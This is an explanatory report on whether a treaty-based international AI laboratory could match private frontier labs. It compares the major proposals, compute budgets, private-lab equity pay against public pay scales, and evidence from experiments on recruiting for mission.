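# Could an Intergovernmental AI Laboratory Match Private Labs in Talent and Speed?

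## The proposals, and what matching a private lab would mean

An intergovernmental AI laboratory is a proposed research body that several governments would found by treaty, pay for and oversee to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Private labs do that work today. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete to build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaigners have published several designs for a joint laboratory. Some would have it work alongside the companies, while others would make it the only lab in the world legally allowed to build frontier models. Critics doubt that a body answering to many governments could hire the best researchers, buy enough chips or work fast enough.

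### What a frontier lab does

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers, so anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the lab's computers show the model text and other data, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve later predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing working code, and the computers adjust the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

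All this takes compute, the processing power of specialized chips, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. It also estimates that the largest training run of 2023 used roughly 10 billion times the compute of the largest in 2010. More compute lets a lab train bigger models on more data and run more experiments at once. Those experiments produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. As a rough sign of the pace of this progress, the report cites a small OpenAI model from 2024 that seemed to perform about as well as the original GPT-4 of March 2023 but cost users 100 to 200 times less.

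In each iteration cycle, somebody proposes a change, somebody approves the chips to test it, the run finishes, and the team learns from the result. Much of what the team learns is never written down, such as which early signs mean a run will fail. Few people have this tacit knowledge at the largest scale. *Article IX*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty with commentary, cites an estimate that David Luan gave in a 2025 interview. Luan, who headed Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do all the economically useful work people do), said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget for a frontier model.

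Juijn and colleagues estimated the cost of a laboratory that would match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026. They assumed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each of which combines two AI chips, and 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. The three-year total was €31.5 billion, including €24.5 billion for chips, networking and buildings and €4.5 billion for staff. That total is now out of date. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that proposes its own joint project, extrapolates from current trends to a single training run costing $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The proportions in the older budget are still instructive, though. Staff account for a seventh of it, so doubling every salary would have added only about 14 percent.

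The remaining input is the freedom to decide quickly, which more money would not provide. A company's head of research can move chips to a promising idea without asking anyone outside the firm, while a treaty body may have to ask its members first.

### Laboratories with rivals and laboratories without

A competing laboratory works alongside private labs and must keep up with them. The Centre for Future Generations has produced the most detailed design for one, named after CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), the think tank's second report on the subject, calls for the operational efficiency of a start-up. The laboratory would set its own salaries and hire without the nationality rules that some European bodies impose. Programme Directors would spend three months defending their plans, then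 run projects of five to seven years with wide freedom over grants and partners. Member states would choose the executive director and vote on strategy but stay out of daily decisions. The leadership would need the members' permission to add a layer of management.

Juijn and colleagues, who have the most developed plan for a competing laboratory, reject CERN's legal form, the treaty organization, because founding one takes years. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body that EU law already provides for. Their plan does not promise parity with private labs at the start. They want the laboratory to be able to push the frontier one day, but they advise against trying to beat American companies at their own methods. They would spread the compute over three to ten neglected lines of research into trustworthy AI, so catching up would depend on at least one of them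 succeeding. The EU has so far announced something more modest, a research body called RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the EU designs it properly, while an opinion piece in Science|Business argues that the European Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

An exclusive laboratory has no lawful rivals, because its members ban all other advanced AI development. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the purest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which nobody outside MAGIC could train a model above a set amount of compute. They expect top researchers to come for the exclusive access to resources, the research itself, the reputation and the funding. Those researchers would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, secrecy agreements with prison as the penalty,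 and a ban on similar work after they leave. MAGIC's mandate would be to build models as safely as possible, explicitly not as soon as possible. It would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, then try to reach the same capability with designs it could prove safe, and only then scale up. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also proposes MAGIC, adds that a global cap on compute would mean the consortium did not have to race.

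*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, has an even longer horizon. Its first phase would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those controls stable, and work on the scientific foundations of powerful but controllable AI would follow. Readers discussing the plan online call its joint laboratory GUARD, and one of them summed up the plan as a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. Someone in that discussion also suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, arguing that revenue would make it more productive. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* describes a narrower monopoly than either of these plans, in which only very high-risk AI would have to stay inside an international joint laboratory, and less dangerous systems would face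 licensing or no international rules.

Forethought's plan is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium behind the first global satellite communications network, and falls between the two types. Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-4, without the project's approval, but the ban would not apply to non-members. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later, and those that stayed out and kept training frontier models would lose AI-related trade. If China did so, the project would be exclusive toward American companies and competing toward Chinese ones.

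Forethought wants the project to be decisively ahead of such outsiders, so it proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but deploying a model, releasing weights or choosing the contractor would need two thirds. Forethought says elsewhere in the series that limiting other countries' influence this way should keep bureaucracy from slowing the project. Forethought also suggests that international ownership would help recruit talented Americans who might hesitate to work for a purely national project, and would make them more willing to accept strict security. The author calls all of this work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

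The complaint "too slow" means something different for each type. For a competing laboratory, it means failing at its task. Chatham House, the British policy institute, notes that working "behind the curve" may make public jobs less attractive to researchers. A laboratory that fell behind could therefore lose its best people and fall further behind. Juijn and colleagues also expect the leader to win most of the customers, so a model that is nearly as good may find few users.

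An exclusive laboratory would have no legal rivals to fall behind. Hausenloy and colleagues accept slower progress in exchange for safety, and some advocates consider the extra time a monopoly's main benefit. Slowness therefore counts against an exclusive laboratory only if delay does harm in other ways. People wait longer for cures, governments may tire of a ban that yields little, and algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute that a forbidden project would need. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the legal threshold over time for this last reason. Evidence that public bodies hire and decide slowly is thus a direct objection to a competing laboratory, but it is an objection to an exclusive one only when combined with evidence that people would evade the ban or that delay does harm.

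### Building, absorbing or contracting

How much a joint laboratory would have to match also depends on what it starts with. One built from scratch, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes, would have to recruit every researcher and order every chip. Juijn and colleagues think even this laboratory would probably have to hire its head of infrastructure from a large technology firm, since few people elsewhere have run large computing clusters.

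Governments could instead absorb one or more private labs, with their staff, weights and data centers. The laboratory would start at the frontier and remain there as long as the staff stayed. MAGIC implies something close to this, because its ban would end the companies' frontier work and it would start from the largest current models, which it could get only from their owners.

Forethought prefers that the project contract a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the development, while the member states supply money and rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) considers a related arrangement, a public-private partnership of the United States and its allies. If a contractor keeps its own staff and pay scales, it matters much less whether a treaty body can pay enough. The remaining questions are how quickly governments would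 approve the contractor's plans, and how well they could control a company that knows more about the work than they do.

### Measuring the gap

The most direct measure of "matching" is the laboratory's lag, in months, behind the best private model. If a private model first reached a certain score on a standard test in January and the laboratory's model reached it in July, the lag on that test is six months. The lag will differ from test to test, and it leaves out models that companies are still testing internally. Under a worldwide ban, there would soon be no private model to compare with. Analysts could then only compare the laboratory's model with the last private one before the ban, or estimate how far the companies would have progressed.

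A new laboratory has no model to assess in its early years, so it also needs to be measured by the time from the signing of the treaty to its first frontier model. The frontier will move during that time, and the model has to match it as of the day the model is completed. The date of the official opening is a poor substitute. Petropoulos and colleagues praise EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, for becoming operational ten months after its proposal. They also report in a footnote that EU auditors found it had recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36, and missed its target. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and the difficulty of finding rare specialists. This measure is of little use for a contracted laboratory, since the company already has a frontier model when it signs.

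Hiring can be measured by the share of job offers that candidates accept. The overall rate can mislead, because a laboratory that approaches only people without better prospects will have a high one. The rate among candidates who also hold an offer from a private lab is more informative. An exclusive laboratory would face no such competing offers, but would compete instead with finance, ordinary software and the specialized AI work that MAGIC's ban would leave legal.

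### The doubt and the reply

Skeptics point to the record of joint science and of public employers. CERN's Large Hadron Collider took a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers to build, and Chatham House says such projects often run late and over budget. An AI laboratory would need scarce chips, and unless it built the most capable systems itself, it would depend on companies for knowledge they prefer to keep. Sympathetic authors concede much of this. Petropoulos and colleagues say that hiring and procurement rules are a problem in EU institutions and that the EU's AI Office struggled to attract renowned leaders and technical talent. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralizing research could make it inefficient and that a variety of groups would probably advance safety research faster. Forethought lists bureaucracy among its main reservations, fearing that it could leave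 the project behind its competitors or, worse, incompetent at controlling what it builds.

Proponents answer that a computing cluster can grow much faster than a particle accelerator because chips and servers are modular, a point Chatham House grants. The computer scientist Holger Hoos expects a CERN for AI to act as a "beacon" for talent worldwide. Public bodies have hired well before. Juijn and colleagues cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's move to Britain's AI Safety Institute and Yoshua Bengio's appointment as scientific director at ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. Governments also have powers that companies lack. Forethought's examples include committing years ahead to buy very large numbers of chips, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental restrictions. Petropoulos and colleagues add the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose success with comparatively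 few resources persuaded them that the richest competitor does not automatically win.

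## What private labs pay and what a treaty body could pay

Private labs pay researchers partly in cash but mostly in shares. An equity grant usually vests over four years, so someone granted $4 million in shares comes to own about $1 million worth each year and forfeits the unvested remainder on leaving. Many grants begin with a cliff, a waiting period in which nothing vests. Some grants are stock options, which let the employee buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant and are worthless if the price never rises. Equity retains people best while a company is growing. If the share price triples, so does the value of the unvested shares an employee would forfeit by quitting.

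Companies also pay retention bonuses to people who stay until a set date. Some large signing bonuses carry a clawback, a clause requiring anyone who leaves early to return part of the money.

Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. Employees have to wait for a stock-market listing or a tender offer, in which the company finds investors to buy their shares. In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in a tender offer, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a commentary on AI pay from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Even after a listing, a lockup can bar staff from selling for some months. Before it listed, Anthropic considered a longer lockup than usual, The Information reported in *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

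### The bidding since 2023

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts OpenAI's staff at 770 and Anthropic's at 300 in late 2023. In mid-2025 Meta began hiring from such labs to staff a new superintelligence lab, and press reports put its signing bonuses at up to $100 million. 宁 recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann called them real, and cheap for the value such people create. But Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure lumped together different kinds of pay.

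Anyone trying to match the offer needs to know whether it is a signing bonus or a multi-year contract. A signing bonus is paid up front, while $100 million over a four-year contract is $25 million a year, paid only while the person stays. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. If the package paid out evenly over four years, the researcher would have given up about three quarters of it.

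OpenAI responded with bonuses and easier vesting terms. In August 2025 it announced one-off bonuses for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, paid over two years, with the largest in the millions of dollars. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that in April OpenAI had cut the wait before new hires' stock begins to vest from the usual 12 months to six, and that in December it abolished the wait. Its stock pay for 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee, across roughly 4,000 employees. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, puts that at about six times what Google paid before it went public, adjusted for inflation. Many roles also had salaries starting above $200,000.

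Private labs' bids for researchers reflect what the labs could lose without them. A frontier training run can cost more than $100 million, so a researcher who improves the training method may save tens of millions in compute. A company also bids for what it would lose if a rival hired the same person. That part of the price has nothing to do with how much work the researcher does, and a ban on private frontier work would remove it.

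The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company's staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. Staff cost the company $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Kabir calculates as $106,920 per person per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarterly total, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). The remainder, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $450,000 per person per year.

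These expenses understate what employees gained, because accountants value a grant on the date the company makes it. Before the listing, staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus other equity awards covering 1.1 billion shares. The shares closed their first day, November 19, at $97.17, more than 33 times that option price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) estimates that the staff's holdings were worth over $270 billion at that price. It also cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees now hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each. Not all of this equity has vested, and former employees own some of it.

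### What public bodies pay

The United Nations pays its professional staff a base salary, which is the same worldwide, plus a post adjustment for the cost of living in each city. The International Civil Service Commission's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* lists a base salary of $153,845 a year in 2026 for a career director at the highest step, after the UN's internal levy. An Under-Secretary-General, the rank of someone who runs a major department, gets $173,372. New York's post adjustment adds 75.6 percent, for totals of about $270,000 and $304,000.

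Staff keep nearly all of that. The internal levy replaces national income tax, and most member states do not tax UN pay. When a country does, a Tax Equalization Fund reimburses the employee, as Devex's *UN salary schedules* explains. By a rough calculation, a single person in California would have to earn about $450,000 before tax to take home $270,000. The UN's best-paid directors therefore take home about as much as the average Anthropic employee, excluding stock, but a researcher would normally enter the UN scale several grades below a director.

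The rules that fix the scale leave little room to respond to a shortage, and they take no account of what AI companies pay. The Commission compares UN pay in New York with the pay of US federal civil servants in Washington and caps it at 117 percent of the US level. In February 2026 the cost of living in New York would have justified a pay index of 179.3, but the Commission set it at 175.6 to stay under that ceiling. Changes to the base scale also need the approval of the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly granted a 1.6 percent rise for 2026, but the post adjustment falls to match, so take-home pay stays the same. FICSA's *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System* (2026) calls this a "no gain/no loss" basis. Later in the year the Commission decided to freeze net pay in New York while it studies the ceiling until July 2028, according to FICSA's *ICSC agrees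 on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly*.

CERN is outside the UN system. Its Council of member states sets its pay scale and reviews it against other employers every five years. Staff pay an internal tax instead of national income tax. Staff in the top grades earn in the low hundreds of thousands of Swiss francs a year. CERN can recruit at that level because no company offers particle physicists a comparable accelerator.

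The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has to compete with the labs for staff. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, or about $190,000, before tax. More than half of that top figure was a special allowance for technical talent, added to an ordinary civil-service salary. Even with the allowance, the top figure was about an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award.

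### Money or rules

If a joint laboratory employed 2,000 people and paid them $1.5 million each per year, all in cash, its wage bill would be $3 billion a year. That pay is somewhat more than Anthropic's average cost per employee. Juijn and colleagues recommend a budget of €30–35 billion over three years for a European laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* compares that sum to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research program. At $1.15 to the euro, the budget is $11.5–13.4 billion a year, and wages would take about a quarter of it.

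A leading lab's compute bill is much larger. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the research firm Sacra. The table compares three possible wage bills with both figures.

| Staff and pay | Cost per year | Share of the European budget | Equivalent in Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at $500,000 | $1 billion | 7–9% | 9 days |
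| 2,000 at $1.5 million | $3 billion | 22–26% | 28 days |
| The same, plus 100 leading researchers at $20 million | $5 billion | 37–43% | 47 days |

The difficulty is paying the stars, as the last row shows. A hundred of them, at $20 million a year each, cost two thirds as much as the other 2,000 people together. Even that salary is less than the $25 million a year that a four-year, $100 million offer would bring, and far less than Meta's reported package of more than $1 billion. Company-wide averages hide how much research leaders earn because they include sales and office staff.

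A public laboratory would have no shares to give its staff, so it would also have to pay them entirely in cash. When a company pays in stock, most of the cost falls on its shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the firm. Stock made up nearly two thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter. Matching the same total pay would therefore take about three times as much cash from the laboratory's budget as from the company's.

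Most people value $1.5 million in cash more than $1.5 million in shares that may collapse. When Microsoft hired nearly the whole team of the start-up Inflection in 2024, ordinary employees' options ended up almost worthless, according to an account cited by 宁. Not every rival pays as much as OpenAI, either. An investor told Fore that research scientists at a start-up in its fourth major funding round might get stock grants of $2–4 million, or $500,000 to $1 million a year over four years. A laboratory paying $1.5 million could beat that.

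For most staff, pay rules would limit salaries before budgets did. Governments that could afford a frontier cluster could afford the people to run it, but no existing international pay scale would let them pay the going rate. For the few dozen most sought-after researchers, money is also a constraint. A smaller laboratory like the European one would reach that limit first, because spending more on wages would leave it less for chips.

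### Ways around the pay scale

The founders could write a special pay scale into the treaty. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund already set their own salaries outside the UN system, and the institutional design by Petropoulos and colleagues gives the laboratory this freedom. But a researcher on $1.5 million tax-free would earn several times as much as any head of government among the members, and ministers would have to defend this every year to finance committees and other public scientists. In practice, salaries may therefore stay well below the scale's maximum. Tax exemption helps because it raises take-home pay without raising the published salary.

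Contracting the work to a company avoids the pay scale, because the employees stay on the company's payroll and keep their shares, while the governments pay a contract price rather than individual salaries. But equity motivates people only while investors expect large profits, and a government contract with a capped fee would lower those expectations. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that Anthropic must now grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". A contractor that had handed control of its best models to a group of governments would be unlikely to get such a valuation, and the governments might have to make up the lost equity value in cash. Contracting therefore preserves private pay best when the public contract is only part of the company's business.

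Secondment is cheaper still, because a company lends researchers for a year or two while continuing to pay them and letting their shares vest. This could work well for particular tasks, such as setting up a cluster. It is a poor basis for a whole laboratory that competes with the lender, because the lender has reason to keep its best people and to recall the others when it needs them. Secondees also have a conflict of interest, since their wealth depends on the share price of a company whose rival they are helping to build. Member states could ask them to put their shares in a blind trust, but unvested shares would still tie them to the company.

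The laboratory might instead buy out the equity that a recruit would forfeit. Companies do this routinely when they hire from one another, but AI valuations have made it very expensive. *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) quotes Andrew Benson's breakdown of what Anthropic employees would hold if the company were worth $2 trillion. The roughly 1,360 people hired in 2025 would have $70–95 million each, and those hired in 2024 $200–300 million each. Smith put the actual valuation, a few days after the listing, at about 80 percent of that.

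After scaling down, a typical recruit from the 2025 group holds shares worth $56–76 million. If these vest evenly over four years, a little under two thirds will remain unvested in late 2026, and compensating the recruit for them would cost roughly $35–48 million. Recruits from the 2024 group have larger holdings, of which about 40 percent, or roughly $64–96 million each, will remain unvested. Buying out 150 of them would cost $10–14 billion, about as much as the European laboratory's total annual spending. These estimates are crude because Benson's ranges spread the shares evenly within each group and the share price changes daily. Still, they show that buyouts could bring in a few leaders but could not staff an institution.

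Waiting would reduce the cost, because the treaty body would not have to buy out shares that had already vested. A researcher who already owns $50 million can also afford to take a lower-paid job. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the question of departures on the day of the listing. The wealth that makes such people expensive to hire today may make them easier to hire in 2028, but salary will attract them less, so the treaty body will have to rely more on other reasons for joining.

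The laboratory could imitate equity more directly by promising each recruit a bonus that vests over four years and grows if the laboratory meets set goals. OpenAI's two-year bonuses of 2025 are a partial model. No government could promise a thirty-fold gain, but neither can a company already worth more than $1 trillion. New Anthropic employees receive shares at the current market price, and a cash bonus on the same schedule is a fairly close substitute. Choosing the goals is harder. Bonuses for reaching new capabilities would reward haste, which many of the laboratory's advocates want to avoid, and bonuses linked to AI companies' share prices would enrich the staff whenever the laboratory's rivals did well. Bonuses for staying, or for passing outside safety reviews, would avoid both problems but would resemble equity less.

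### Pay under a ban

All these remedies assume that private labs keep bidding for researchers. An exclusive laboratory would face a different market, because its members would have outlawed the work for which companies now pay most. Quartz describes the present bidding as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The labs would save money if they capped pay together, but none can risk doing so alone. A ban would end this contest. Labs now pay researchers so much partly because they fear their rivals and partly because good researchers save compute. The first reason would disappear, but the second would remain, since the laboratory would still have expensive training runs to improve.

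How far pay would fall is uncertain. Before its listing, Google awarded stock worth about $250,000 per employee in today's money, which gives some idea of what a very successful technology company paid when there was no race for frontier researchers. Adding a salary of similar size brings the total to around $500,000, the figure in the first row of the table. This is also close to the €500,000 that Juijn and colleagues assumed for their European laboratory. Their figure looks low for a laboratory that has to compete with OpenAI, but more realistic for one that does not.

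The researchers would still have other choices. Trading firms pay very well for the same mathematical and programming skills. Chip designers, ordinary software companies and developers of permitted, specialized AI would want them too, and the private labs could keep selling products based on models that the ban left legal. Researchers who had already sold enough stock could retire. The ban would therefore help the laboratory most in recruiting younger researchers, who need a job and would have few places to practice their specialty. It would help least in recruiting the early employees of the leading labs, who know the most about training at scale and no longer need a salary.

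Losing researchers to countries outside the treaty is the more serious risk. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the hiring contest among Chinese labs, reports that an ordinary researcher there now expects 2–3 million yuan a year (very roughly $300,000–400,000), and that a handful of people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). If China stayed out, as Forethought's plan allows for, its labs could try to hire researchers who had lost their jobs in America because of the ban. Language, visas and export-control law would deter many of them, but the rules on later employment that MAGIC's designers propose would bind only people who had joined the consortium.

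A ban would also destroy much of the equity that a competing laboratory would have to buy out, because shares in a company barred from building frontier models would be worth far less. Employees can foresee this loss, which gives many of the people the laboratory needs a financial reason to oppose its creation. Anthropic's staff alone had more than $270 billion at stake on the first day of trading. Governments could soften that opposition by compensating shareholders or by letting the companies keep their existing products, but compensation on anything like that scale would cost far more than the ban saved in salaries.

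## Recruiting on mission instead of money

If a joint laboratory cannot match private pay, it has to offer researchers something else they want. Advocates usually name a public purpose, the prestige of an international institution, freedom to choose research problems, and access to a lot of compute. People accept lower pay for a job that is better in other ways, a trade economists call a compensating differential.

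To recruit this way, the laboratory would need top researchers who value mission, colleagues and compute enough to give up most of their pay, not just a tenth of it. It would also have to offer more of these things than the companies do. That is hard for a laboratory that competes with private labs, which already have huge clusters, famous colleagues and a stated mission to benefit humanity. A university researcher with a handful of chips would gain a lot of compute by joining, while someone at Anthropic would probably lose some. An exclusive laboratory is much better placed, since nobody could lawfully do the work anywhere else. In either case, enough of the researchers willing to take less pay must also be very good at training models, and they must stay willing after they join.

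### What experiments on public pay found

How much pay scientists would give up for research freedom is hard to measure, because the best ones tend to get more of both. A 2004 study of postdoctoral biologists avoided this problem by comparing several job offers that each person had at the same time. Offers with more freedom to do and publish science paid less, even among jobs outside universities, though this result depended on comparing offers to the same person.

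So some scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, but the money at stake in a biologist's job offers is tiny compared with a frontier researcher's shares. That freedom was also largely the freedom to publish, which a laboratory guarding its model weights would have to limit. On this evidence, a secretive laboratory might have to pay more than an open one to hire the same person.

Some officials have the opposite worry, that good pay attracts people who care less about the public. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this in Mexico, where the federal government was hiring 350 community development agents for poor and often violent municipalities. The program advertised the job at 106 sites, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) at 65 of them, chosen at random, and 3,750 at the other 41 (J-PAL, *The Role of Financial Incentives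 in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*).

The higher wage drew applicants who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22 percent more in their last job. They also scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, on an index of public-service motivation, so the lower wage did not attract more dedicated applicants. The share of people who accepted an offer rose from 43 to 58 percent with the higher wage.

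Dal Bó and colleagues put the elasticity of labor supply at around 2, meaning that a 1 percent rise in pay attracts about 2 percent more recruits. If the same elasticity held for AI researchers, a laboratory that could recruit 2,000 of them at $1.5 million a year would get about 220 at $500,000, and about 30 at the roughly $190,000 that the UK AI Security Institute offered in 2025. These figures extrapolate far beyond the one-third difference in pay that the Mexican experiment covered, so they are an illustration, not a forecast. A dedicated minority of researchers may also hardly respond to pay at all.

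Another Mexican finding probably carries over better. Every extra ten kilometers between home and the job cut acceptance by 2.7 percentage points among people offered the lower wage, but distance made almost no difference among those offered the higher wage. Higher pay also offset violence and poverty in the place of work. A joint laboratory might ask recruits to move abroad, undergo vetting and let the authorities monitor their private lives. If it also pays badly, it will lack the most reliable way to get people to accept these conditions.

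Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, also measured how well the recruits worked. In 2010 Zambia's government was hiring two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. The researchers randomly split the 48 districts in half. Posters in one half appealed to people who wanted to serve their community, while posters in the other promised skills and a career in the health service. The job was the same, and everyone hired learned about the career ladder during a year of shared training, so any later difference in performance came from who had applied.

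The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. On average they seemed slightly less devoted to the community, though the difference was not statistically clear. The highest-ranked applicants, from whom the hiring panels mostly chose, showed no gap in devotion. Recruits from the career districts made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children in their areas fell by 25 percent relative to the other districts.

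Ashraf and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model, in which a person applies if

p × U − c > V

Here p is the chance of getting the job, U is the value of having it, c is the cost of applying and V is the value of the person's best alternative. U includes material rewards and the satisfaction of helping others. By assumption, V rises faster with ability than U does, because private work rewards talent more. Very able people therefore apply only if they care a great deal about the work. Better material rewards attract people of higher ability, and the most able applicants remain highly motivated.

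For frontier researchers, V includes an equity grant worth millions. The model implies that a laboratory that underpaid its researchers would attract only a few brilliant people, though they would be unusually devoted.

Zambia's labor market was very different from San Francisco's. Just over half of the people qualified to apply had been out of work or in unpaid work during the previous year. The posters also varied the prospect of promotion, not the starting wage, so the trial is most useful as evidence about careers. A joint laboratory could give young researchers experience of very large training runs, which almost no university can. That experience is one of the better substitutes for pay, but MAGIC's proposed ban on similar work after leaving would destroy much of its value.

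### The UK AI Security Institute

The closest existing test of the claim is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in London, which recruits from the same small group of people as the private labs and pays them far less. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that other countries are starting to treat AISI as a model, and describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

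The AI Security Institute has hired well. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. In a job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the institute promises colleagues who have worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

*Reflections on AISI* gives Geoffrey Irving's reasons for leaving DeepMind for the institute in December 2023: he thought that technical safety research was moving too slowly and that governments had a large role to play in coordinating AI developers. Within days of arriving, he was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. He calls AISI his favorite job to date. He had expected to give up technical research when he left DeepMind, because companies had more compute and better access to frontier models, but he now thinks independent researchers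 can do far more than he had assumed. He concedes that some work, such as full-scale reinforcement learning, is easiest inside a company. A joint laboratory with its own frontier models would not have that disadvantage.

Mission alone did not achieve this, and AISI also needed an exemption from the normal hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* explains that AISI's candidates are used to going from application to first day in about a week. British civil-service jobs normally require open competition. The Commission let AISI skip it for a small number of specialist posts, provided that AISI held technical and behavioral interviews and reported on its use of the exemption. The Commission then raised the limit as AISI showed that the process worked. A treaty body would need many governments, instead of one regulator,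 to grant it similar freedom.

How long people stay is less clear, because AISI does not appear to have published a turnover rate. Irving is leaving after about two years, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit research organization in the San Francisco Bay Area. In his farewell post, he invited experienced people to apply for his job. Leung has stayed, and the Cabinet Office announced her promotion to Vice-Chair in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director, but by late November the directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

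AISI is a weaker precedent for staffing a whole laboratory than for recruiting its leaders. It has shown that a government can hire prominent people from private labs at a fraction of their market pay, but its hundred technical staff are only about a thirtieth of the workforce that Juijn and colleagues budgeted for. People who fear advanced AI may also be willing to take a pay cut to test it for dangers, as AISI does, but not to help build it.

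### Mission and dissent inside the private labs

Private labs have recruited on mission too, and Anthropic did so with great success. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. This small, motivated group caught up with much larger companies.

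Anthropic offered its early employees equity as well as a mission, and the equity has since made many of them extremely rich. They could not have known this in 2021, so they may not have joined for the money. But Anthropic's success doesn't show that similar people would have joined an employer that could never have made them rich.

Growth has diluted Anthropic's original culture. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, a source told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. All candidates go through a culture interview. One recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety's sake and the stock went to zero. On the website Blind, an anonymous writer said they had told the interviewer that worthless stock would make them unhappy, and thought the answer was badly received. The company does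 not negotiate over pay, but some applicants spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching, which suggests that they can learn to give the expected answer.

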